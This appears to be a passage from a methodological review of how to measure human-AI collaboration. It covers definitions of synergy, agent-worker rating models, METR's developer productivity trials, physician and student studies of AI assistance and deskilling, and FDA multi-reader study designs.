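Riedl and Weidmann call a gain over people working alone "synergy". *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, calls that gain "augmentation" and keeps "synergy" for pairs that beat both the person and the AI. On the mathematics questions in *ChatBench*, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, which is synergy by the first definition but only augmentation by the second. The 29-point gain cannot be added to the 56% that people scored alone to show that the pairs beat GPT-4o's 71%, because the gain is an estimate adjusted for ability and difficulty, while the 56% is a raw average.

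Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also require the pair to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. They record whether the person's first judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision are right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. They argue that synergy depends on how well the person and the AI correct each other's errors.

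The doctor and model described earlier show how hard this is. Of their 100 cases, only the model was right in 30 and only the doctor in 10. If the final decision always follows a judgement they share, the doctor must keep more of those 10 correct answers than they reject of the model's 30 to beat the model. A doctor who keeps 8 can reject at most 7. If the model got 95 cases right, the doctor would have at most 5 errors to correct, and rejecting 5 correct answers would cancel the benefit of correcting them all.

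In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI can erode the human correction that synergy needs. They also found that synergy is still possible despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, if the person and the AI make different mistakes.

Their framework suits software that reads a scan and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A chatbot's judgement is not fixed in advance, because it depends on what the person asks. An evaluator could use the model's answer to a standard prompt, but whoever writes that prompt is then a hidden operator again.

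Riedl and Rosas define synergy in terms of information. Suppose a safe opens with a two-part code, and the person and the AI each know one part. Neither can open it alone, but together they can. Partial information decomposition splits what the human (H) and the AI (A) reveal about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(H, A; Y) = unique to H + unique to A + redundant + synergistic

The mutual information I(H, A; Y) is how much knowing both H and A reduces uncertainty about Y. Redundant information is available from either H or A alone, and synergistic information is available only from both together.

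The data provide three quantities (the information from H, from A and from both), but there are four parts to find, so the analyst needs a rule for one of them. Suppose H gives 0.3 bits, A gives 0.5 and the two together give 0.7. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts, 0.3 bits, which leaves 0.2 bits of synergy. If another rule set redundancy at 0.1 bits, the same scores would give zero synergy.

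Riedl and Rosas try to avoid this dependence by looking at questions that were hard for people and that the AI could not solve alone. Neither the person nor the AI can contribute much alone on such questions, so almost nothing can be redundant or unique. People still improved with the AI, by an estimated 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01) on questions the AI could not solve. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could solve, which is evidence against their merely copying its answers.

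This is good evidence that the conversation produced something the solo scores did not reflect, but it is harder to say whether it came from the person or the model. *ChatBench* looked at questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that its users answered correctly. In 49% of those conversations with GPT-4o, and 43% of those with Llama, the model had given the user the correct answer. Riedl and Rosas would count this as synergy because the answer appeared only when the person and the model worked together. A safety evaluator could equally say that the model already had the capability and the solo prompt failed to elicit it. Riedl co-wrote both analyses of these data, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

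Synergy in any of these senses differs from the interaction in the score equation. If every model helped every person by the same amount, every pair might score higher than either partner working alone, even with no interaction between particular people and particular models.

### Workers, agents and interfaces

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired the same people with different AI systems. In the study, 93 American workers completed 386 sessions on 165 professional tasks in their own fields, producing spreadsheets, slides and similar work. The researchers randomly assigned one of five AI agents to each session. Three ran in a text terminal: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. The others were Claude Cowork, which has a graphical interface for non-developers, and Manus, which runs in a browser.

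Their rating system borrows from multiplayer video games, where a company wants to rate individual players from team results. It treats the score for a session, from 0 to 100, as a sum:

y = a + h + ε

In this equation, a is the agent's skill, h is the worker's skill at collaborating with agents, and ε is noise. After each session, the system compares the score with its prediction and adjusts both skill estimates, changing the more uncertain one more. Suppose the predicted score is 70 and the pair scores 80. If the variance is 25 for the agent's skill, 100 for the worker's and 75 for the noise, the agent's estimate rises by 10 × 25/200 = 1.25 points and the worker's by 10 × 100/200 = 5. The system treats the remaining 3.75 points as noise.

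Claude Code ranked first among the three terminal agents, although Codex outperforms it when the agents work without people, both in the team's tests and on public leaderboards. Claude Cowork ranked above Claude Code. Both ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, according to Shao and colleagues, share the same implementation, so any real difference between them most likely comes from the interface. With about 77 sessions per agent and an assumed standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would typically separate two agents by about 3 points.

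The interface is thus a third source of variation, alongside the operator and the model. An evaluator who tests each model in only one interface will attribute the interface's effect to the model. This matters most when the products are meant for different users. Accountants may do better with a graphical program and programmers with a terminal, so a ranking of two such products could depend on who took part in the test.

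The rating equation has no term for such a fit between worker and agent, or for task difficulty. Because workers did tasks from their own occupations, someone in a field with hard tasks may look less skilled than someone in a field with easy ones. Random assignment prevents this problem when comparing agents, but not when comparing workers.

The marking adds some uncertainty too. Two AI agents, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, scored the work, and their marks correlated at 0.72 with official scores on a sample of 135 pieces. Both graders were also contestants, whereas OpenAI's Codex competed without a grader from its own company. Averaging the two graders' marks reduces any favouritism but may not remove it. If the same graders marked the solo tests, favouritism would have to be stronger when a person had taken part to explain the change in ranking.

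Workers with more practical experience of language models tended to have higher ratings. Shao and colleagues call experience the primary driver of collaboration skill, but the correlation was 0.297, so experience accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ranks. The correlation may also arise partly because people who find AI easy to use choose to use it more.

### What has to be crossed

Adding 10 points to every agent in this rating system and subtracting 10 from every worker would leave all its predictions the same. Claude Code's rating of 74.8 therefore means little by itself, and only the differences between agents matter. Agents can be compared if shared workers connect them. Shao and colleagues ask for every two agents to have at least one worker in common, but a chain is enough in principle. If one worker has used A and B and another has used B and C, the analyst can compare A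 with C.

Linking two agents through a single worker is unreliable, though. If that worker has a knack for agent B, or had a bad day with agent A, the error affects the comparison between A and B and any other comparison that relies on it. Such errors average out only when many workers link each pair of agents. Random assignment also helps, provided people don't leave for reasons related to the agent. The study collected 386 sessions, whereas five from each of 93 workers would have made 465. If frustrating agents led some workers to quit, the people who remained would differ slightly between agents.

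Crossing also lets people carry what they learn from one model to the next. Suppose B is 5 points better than A, and practice adds 4 points to each person's second score. People who use A first will score 9 points higher with B, while those who use B first will score only 1 point higher with B. If half the people use each order, the average difference is the correct 5 points.

Balancing the order fails if people learn more from using one model than the other. Suppose A often misinterprets vague requests, so people who start with it learn to write clearly and gain 8 points in their second session, while people who start with B gain only 2. B's apparent leads in the two groups are then 13 and 3 points, which average 8 instead of the true 5. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second, but a habit of writing clear prompts doesn't fade that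 way. The evaluator should therefore report the first session's results separately, since nothing could have carried over into it from another model in the study, and use the later sessions to measure learning. Practice before the trial can also reduce the problem, because people do most of their learning in advance.

Feedback affects how much people learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found tentative evidence of higher synergy in those where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants got this feedback and negative synergy when they didn't. Other differences between the experiments may explain these results, but they suggest that someone's ability measured without feedback may poorly predict their ability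 after a month of seeing results.

### Does ability carry over to another model?

An employer can test candidates on one model and expect the results to hold after an upgrade if ability with AI is mostly general, but the test will soon be out of date if that ability is mostly specific to the model. Splitting the variance in people's scores into general proficiency and the fit between person and model shows which is the case. If general proficiency has a variance of 80 and fit has a variance of 20, people's true scores with two different models will have a correlation of 80/(80 + 20) = 0.8. With variances of 30 and 70, the correlation would be only 0.3.

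The observed correlation will be lower than the true correlation because each score contains noise. If only half the variance in each set of scores is real, even a perfect true correlation will appear as 0.5. An evaluator would then be wrong to conclude that half of AI skill is specific to the model. The evaluator can correct for the noise by using repeated trials for each person-model pair.

Shao and colleagues' additive equation assumes that a worker's skill is the same with every agent. An analyst could check this with their data by estimating each worker's skill from sessions with four of the agents and seeing how well it predicts that worker's score with the fifth. Weidmann and Deming ran a similar check, using a new task, code-breaking, instead of a new partner.

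Even a good result would apply only to models like the ones in the study. Two chatbots that both answer typed questions may call for much the same skill, while an agent that works alone for an hour may depend more on how well the person can specify a task and check the result. Two models are also too few to show how the combined score changes as models improve. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone and by 5 to 9 points when they worked with users, but many different curves would fit the scores of two models. Having too few models is also a problem for item response theory when models are the test-takers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang et al., 2026) studies how small or unusually distributed sets of models can distort its conclusions.

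### When the best model depends on the user

An evaluator can sometimes rank models even when there is an interaction. In the earlier example, the size of B's lead over A depended on the operator, but B was the better choice for both skilled and unskilled operators.

The order can also reverse. Suppose these are the combined scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators | 80 | 74 |
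| Unskilled operators | 50 | 60 |

If half the users are skilled, A averages 65 and B averages 67. If 80% are skilled, A averages 74 and B about 71. The two tie when 62.5% of users are skilled, and A leads above that. Collecting more data won't produce one ranking that holds for everybody, because A's true score is higher with skilled users and B's is higher with unskilled users.

An overall figure for "model capability" is then an average that depends on the mix of users. A firm that knows its own mix can still use it. A safety evaluator worried about skilled attackers should look at A's score of 80, even if B does better for most people. A published result meant for both the firm and the evaluator would have to include the scores at each level of operator skill and specify which interface the operators used.

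## Changing the operator's skill, or testing it without the AI

Testing each person with several models shows how much operators differ, but not whether teaching or practice would raise their scores. To find that out, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the operator's proficiency. They can also have people work with the model and then test what they can do without it.

### Training people or recruiting skilled ones

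The first method is to add a training arm to a trial. Researchers randomly assign some participants to a course in using AI, and then everyone does the same tasks with the same model. If the trained group reliably scores higher, the course caused the difference.

Recruiting people who already differ in skill is usually cheaper, for example 50 people who use chatbots every day and 50 who have hardly used one. But nobody assigned these people to their skill levels, so the daily users may also be younger or better at the task itself, have jobs that suit AI, or have kept using chatbots because they got good results from the start.

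Researchers can still randomly assign access to the model within each skill level. But if the model adds 20 points for daily users and 8 for beginners, a year of daily use would not necessarily raise a beginner's gain to 20. A firm deciding whether to pay for a course therefore needs a trial with a training arm.

A course on using AI at work may also teach people something about the work. Four groups can separate the two effects, as in these invented scores:

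| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50 | 60 |
| Trained | 53 | 72 |

Training adds 12 points to the score with AI and 3 points without it, so only 9 of the 12 come from people using the AI better. Those 9 points are an interaction, which takes many more participants to measure precisely. If the budget is small, the researcher can leave out the two groups without AI and still learn whether training raises scores with AI, though not why it does.

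Some people assigned to the course will skip it. The analyst should still count them in the training group, because people who choose to attend may differ from those who don't. If the training group scores 6 points higher overall and 60% of its members attended, the effect on those who attended was about 6/0.6 = 10 points. This assumes that the course had no effect on those who skipped it and that nobody in the other group took it.

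### Experienced developers and an unfamiliar tool

The best-known trial of AI in programming had no training arm, which is partly why its result is hard to interpret. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran it in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers, each working on an open-source project they knew very well. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

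Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

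Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in their general speed largely cancel out. The tasks still varied a lot in difficulty, and the team used the forecasts to allow for that:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The developer made the forecast before the coin flip, so the flip can't have influenced it. The trial's main result was a β of about 0.17, which means that tasks took 19% longer with AI, since e^0.17 is about 1.19. The 95% confidence interval is 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder.

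The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%. After the trial, they still thought AI had shortened it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

One possible explanation is that the developers didn't yet know how to use the tool. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues gave everyone basic training and occasional feedback, and judged that the developers used Cursor about as well as the researchers did. Because everyone was trained, the trial can't measure the training's effect. The remaining evidence about skill comes from comparing more and less experienced users.

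Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks each developer completed also made little difference. This is evidence against the slowdown being a brief effect of getting used to the tool, but eight tasks of about two hours each give only about 16 hours of practice.

Becker and colleagues also grouped tasks by how many hours of Cursor experience the developer had at the time. The slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, corrected their reported Cursor experience to over 100 hours before the trial. Including that developer's tasks changes the result for experienced users from about 25% faster to roughly no effect.

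These data have several possible explanations. Practice may not help, it may help a great deal after the first 50 hours, or the one fast developer may have had work that suited the tool. Even if both experienced developers had been faster, practice might not have been the cause, because the hours of practice were not randomly assigned. Becker and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret the result and that they have not shown that much more experienced users would still be slower.

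They also point out that experience with AI could produce an apparent speedup by making people worse without it. Suppose a developer always takes 60 minutes for a certain kind of task with AI. Without AI, the same task takes 60 minutes at first and 75 after a year of relying on AI. The measured time saving has risen from zero to 20%, though the developer is no faster with AI. Anyone studying the effect of practice should therefore report both times as well as the ratio.

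The trial has somewhat better evidence about domain skill. For the later half of the tasks, developers rated beforehand how familiar they were with that type of work, and AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks. One developer, who was using a Git feature for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate, and familiar tasks may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways. Still, it suggests that the 19% slowdown applies to experts working on their own code, and that the same tools might have sped up a newcomer to the project.

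### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on over 800 tasks, and a random draw again decided whether they could use AI on each. This time they earned $50 an hour.

| | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
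| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the real time savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

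Random assignment can't correct for this, because developers withhold the tasks before they are randomized. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 60 minutes without AI. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40, so the average with AI is 48 minutes and the true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the 40 tasks that AI helps with, the average with AI for the remaining 80 is 52.5 minutes, and even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 12.5%. If the developer withholds all 40, the trial will find no saving.

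The missing developers are a bigger problem for measuring operator skill. METR says it is probably missing the most active users of AI. These are likely to include many of the people who use it best. After the first trial, one participant had already said they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work. Lower pay probably made refusals more common in the second trial.

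But someone's unwillingness to work without AI doesn't prove that it makes them faster. The developers in the first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards. Some found that the work took less effort with AI, which may be reason enough to prefer it. The same doubt applies to the survey METR published in May 2026. According to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*, technical staff in that survey said AI had made them roughly twice as valuable to their organisations.

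Measurement had also become harder. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. Some said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look quicker than it is.

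The change from 19% slower to 18% faster also can't be attributed to better models alone, because the returning developers had had months to practise, and the tools, the pay and the choice of tasks had all changed too. To separate the effect of better models from that of more skilled users, METR could have randomly assigned some of the returning developers to the tools of early 2025, though it would have had even more trouble finding volunteers.

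METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the condition without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the ones that suit AI, but they would no longer work on their own projects, an unusual feature of the original trial. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but it would deter even more of the keenest AI users and would require more people, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out.

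An evaluator who only wants to know what skilled people can achieve with AI can avoid the problem by recruiting the enthusiasts and recording their scores with the AI, without measuring uplift.

### Physicians who had training first

The American physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues had no training in using GPT-4, and access to it raised their scores by only about 2 points. In a trial in Pakistan, physicians were trained before they were tested, and the benefit was much larger. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes this trial, which included 60 licensed physicians and ran from December 2024 to May 2025. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the work, the 58 physicians analysed had all taken 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise when the AI is wrong. Those with GPT-4o then averaged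 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with conventional online resources.

Neither trial can show that training raised the benefit from 2 points to 28. The trial in Pakistan trained everybody, then randomly assigned access to GPT-4o. Its public registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes the same plan, with at least 10 hours of training for every participant and a comparison of physicians with and without ChatGPT. The trial therefore fills in only the trained row in the table of four groups.

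Using the American trial as the untrained row would repeat the mistake of comparing model A used by skilled operators with model B used by unskilled ones. The physicians in Pakistan scored 43% without a model, while the Americans scored 74%, so the physicians in Pakistan may have had far more room to improve, with or without training. They also used a later model, and the two scores may not be on the same scale. Some of the extra gain may well come from the training, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

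The trial is still useful to a health service that intends to train all its doctors before giving them a chatbot, because the 28-point difference is direct evidence that the chatbot greatly benefits trained doctors like these. To find out whether the course is worth its cost, the service would have to randomise doctors before the course. It could put half of them on a waiting list and test everyone with the chatbot before that half takes the course. Everyone eventually gets the training, which should make it easier to recruit volunteers.

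A second trial in Pakistan tested one part of AI-use skill, the ability to reject bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 comparison of physicians who received recommendations containing errors with physicians who received error-free ones. All of them had completed 20 hours of training and could choose whether to consult the model. Because the researchers controlled the errors, they could measure how much bad advice worsens trained physicians' diagnostic reasoning. As in the first trial, all the physicians were trained, so the comparison can't show whether training protects people from such errors. An evaluator could test this by adding two groups of untrained physicians and giving one of them the same errors.

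### Taking the AI away

Everything so far measures people while they have the model, or compares them with similar people working without it. Time spent with the model may also change a person's own skill, as Becker and colleagues feared. To measure that change, a researcher has to randomly assign people to practise with or without AI and then test everyone without it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand pupils an exam without AI after they had practised with or without it. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had the same underlying model but was given instructions designed to protect learning,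 and which offered hints without directly revealing the answer. A third group practised without AI.

| | Practice, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The GPT Base group learned less than pupils who had no help. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm, but KQED reports that its users, whose practice scores more than doubled, did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both groups with AI were learning faster.

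Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting answers from it instead of working them out. This is plausible, but the trial randomised which chatbot pupils had, not how they thought about the problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this distinction about such trials in general, which establish that the tool's design matters but leave the mental process behind the effect less certain.

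Pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work. A questionnaire would therefore have been a poor substitute for the exam.

Adults learning a professional skill can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

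The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 26 completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), with a wide confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 because the groups were so small. Adjusting for speed on a warm-up exercise made almost no difference.

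Both this study and the one with schoolchildren report a loss of "17%", but they calculate it differently. The pupils' grades were 17% lower than the control group's. The programmers' scores were 17 percentage points lower than their control group's 67%, a relative loss of about a quarter. The tests were so different that the figures don't show which group lost more in practical terms.

The recordings suggest that the programmers without AI learned more because their errors forced them to understand the ideas that make Trio difficult. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and more of their errors involved those ideas. The groups' scores differed most on the quiz questions about finding errors, which is the skill a programmer needs to check code written by AI.

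Quiz scores among people with the assistant varied with how they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six patterns. Four people handed the whole job to the AI. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average without AI. The slowest group, four people who repeatedly asked the AI to find or check their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%.

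People chose these patterns themselves, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been more capable or more curious to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) therefore calls the trial's average effect causal but the difference between patterns only descriptive. A trial could test whether the patterns cause that difference by randomly assigning some users to an assistant that explains but won't write code, much as GPT Tutor withheld answers.

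The result also covers only about an hour of learning. Participants had instructions to work as fast as they could, received a flat fee, and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Someone who will need the library for months has more reason to study it. Shen and Tamkin also did not measure how skilfully people prompted the assistant or test anyone with it afterwards, so the AI group may have learned something about using AI that the quiz did not measure. Checking this would require a second test of each group with the assistant available.

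The effect of AI on someone's skill depends heavily on what the person still has to do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a preregistered trial with 968 people in which participants practised empathic communication themselves while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, which is a large gain.

Testing people without AI also requires checking that they don't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only lowered this to about 25%, so the researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and use screen recordings to stop it. Cheating during practice would make a real effect look smaller. If 35% of the control group secretly used AI and learned as little as the AI group, a true gap of 17 points would appear as about 11.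 Cheating on the final test is worse, because the score no longer measures the person alone.

### Professionals who already had the skill

Pupils and programmers learning a new library may fail to acquire a skill, while experienced professionals could lose one they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

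Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that points out possible growths. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the detection rate in examinations without the software was 28.4% before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5.

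This study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI or continue without it, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the fall. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

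The odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction of AI were about 0.73 times the odds before, and 0.69 times when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. A shift towards younger or female patients, in whom doctors find fewer adenomas, therefore probably doesn't explain the fall, though other differences in patients or working conditions might.

There is also evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study of colonoscopy with AI by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study a reassuring signal. A randomised trial could settle the question by introducing the software at some centres and delaying it at others, then comparing examinations done without AI between the two groups.

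If the loss of skill is real, it also affects how researchers should read uplift, because the choice of baseline can reverse its sign. The detection rate with the software was 25.3%, which is 2.9 points above the 22.4% that doctors achieved without it in the same period, but 3.1 points below the 28.4% from before it arrived. Both differences could be due to chance, since the 25.3% comes from 734 examinations and has a standard error of 1.6 points.

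Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, raises this possibility about earlier randomised trials in a media release on Scimex. Those trials found that AI raised detection rates, but the doctors in the comparison groups may already have become worse at working without it. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because the same doctors may work in both groups. Such a trial can correctly measure the immediate effect of switching the software off and still overstate what a hospital gained by introducing it.

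### What an assisted score says about a person

These results show why someone can do well with AI and badly without it. If the model does most of the work, the combined score depends on the person mainly where the model fails. Suppose the model is right on a share q of the questions, and the person catches and fixes a share c of its mistakes without ever spoiling a correct answer. The combined score is:

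q + (1 − q)c

Suppose one candidate can answer 60% of the questions alone and fix 60% of the model's mistakes, while for another both figures are 20%. With a model that is right 70% of the time, they score 88% and 76%, a gap of 12 points. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they score 96% and 92%, a gap of only 4 points, although they are still 40 points apart when they work alone.

The better the model, the less an examiner can learn from an assisted exam about the person taking it. An examiner would need about 28 times as many questions to distinguish these two candidates as reliably with the 90% model as without any model. A weaker candidate who accepts everything the model suggests would score 90%, and could beat an expert who overrules it too often.

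A certificate that someone can read an X-ray or repair a program therefore needs a test without AI. The assisted test is still useful, because domain skill doesn't guarantee that someone will use a model well, as the physicians in Goh's study showed. An employer who wants to know about both skills should ask for both scores. The certificate should name the model used in the assisted test and give the date of the unassisted test, since a person's skill may fade after months of working with AI.

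Testing people without AI is easier to justify when their job is to catch the model's mistakes, because they need enough skill of their own to recognise them. It is harder to justify for testing whether programmers remember a command they could look up, since the test is artificial if they will always have AI at work. An examiner can test for the skill of catching mistakes directly by planting errors in the model's advice and counting how many the candidate finds, much as the researchers in Pakistan did with physicians. The errors should be of the kinds that current models make, and they should be mixed with plenty of correct advice so that a candidate can't pass by distrusting everything.

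## Older practice: medical reader studies and military operational tests

Medical regulators and armed forces were distinguishing operator performance from device performance long before chatbot testing began. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a partly automated reader of cervical smears in 1995. The device contained neural networks, according to the FDA scientists Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*. Radiology has since produced the most developed method for measuring what software adds to a clinician's performance. Military testers have paid more attention to the crew and how it works with the machine.

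### Two tests of the same software

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a scan that may be abnormal, such as a possible lung nodule, and a clinician decides what they are. In its guidance, the FDA asks for two kinds of evidence about this software. The first is standalone performance, which Petrick and colleagues define as the software's performance with little or no interaction with a clinician. The manufacturer runs the software on a fixed set of images already known to be normal or abnormal and reports its sensitivity (the share of abnormal images that it flags) and specificity (the share of normal images that it does not flag).

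In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software being tested. Petrick and colleagues say the FDA generally requires a reader study when a clinician has to interact with the device or interpret its output. Manufacturers of medical image analyzers, one class of this software, must show that their product improves readers' performance.

Standalone tests are much cheaper because they don't require recruiting readers, but *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* notes that these tests can't show the effect of the AI's assistance. In *Examining the effectiveness of a deep learning-based computer-aided breast cancer detection system*, the researchers ran the software alone on 230 sets of ultrasound images and gave readers only 52 of them.

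The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists several reasons why accurate software may not help readers. The benefit can depend on whether the software's marks appear during the first look or after it, on their size, shape and number, and on whether readers know which abnormalities the software is designed to detect. Two products with identical standalone scores could therefore help the same radiologist by different amounts.

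### The multi-reader multi-case design

Manufacturers usually run reader studies with a multi-reader multi-case design. A fully crossed version, where every reader reads every case under both conditions, can work like this:

1. The researchers collect cases that the developer did not use to build the software, and establish the correct answer for each.
2. They recruit clinicians who resemble the eventual users, and train them on the software and the rating scale with cases that are not in the test.
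3. Each reader interprets all the cases in random order, half of them with the software and half without.
4. The readers wait several weeks, so that they forget the cases. This is the washout period.
5. Each reader interprets all the cases again in a new order, with the two conditions swapped.
6. The researchers compare each reader's two sets of results, and calculate how much the average difference could change with other readers and other cases.

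The FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks between reading sessions and asks for supporting data if the manufacturer chooses a different gap. Without a washout, a reader who missed a tumour in the first session might find it in the second because they remembered the software's mark.

A washout removes memories of particular images, but readers may keep habits they learned from the software. A reader who has learned to check the edges of a scan because the software often marks them will probably still do so a month later. Training readers before the test and swapping the conditions between sessions reduce this problem.

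Software intended only as a second check can be tested with a quicker design. The reader first interprets the case alone, then immediately sees the software's marks and can revise the answer. This needs no washout period, but the reader also gets a second look at the image. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues who answered before seeing the AI's opinion also got a second look. The FDA accepts this order if it matches how clinicians will use the product.

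Some studies are not fully crossed. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* mentions a split-plot design, in which separate groups of readers can each read their own share of the cases. This reduces the readers' work, but the FDA notes that a fully crossed design offers the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

### Readers and cases as samples

Suppose four readers each interpret 100 cases twice, with these invented results:

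| Reader | Correct without software | Correct with software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior 1 | 84 | 85 | 1 |
| Senior 2 | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| Junior 1 | 70 | 79 | 9 |
| Junior 2 | 66 | 78 | 12 |
| Average | 75 | 81 | 6 |

With the software, each reader got 4 cases wrong that they had got right without it. Together, the readers changed 40 wrong answers to right and 16 right answers to wrong. An analyst who treats the 400 pairs of readings as independent will report a gain of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 9.6.

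That interval is too narrow for a claim about radiologists in general, because only four took part and their gains ranged from 1 to 12. Treating the four as a random sample of readers widens the interval to about −2.5 to 14.5. The software clearly changed these readers' results, but the study is too small to show that it would help radiologists on average.

The cases are a sample too. A different 100 might include more of the small tumours that the software is good at finding. For a fully crossed study with R readers and C cases, the variance of the average gain is:

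σ²(reader)/R + σ²(case)/C + σ²(rest)/(RC)

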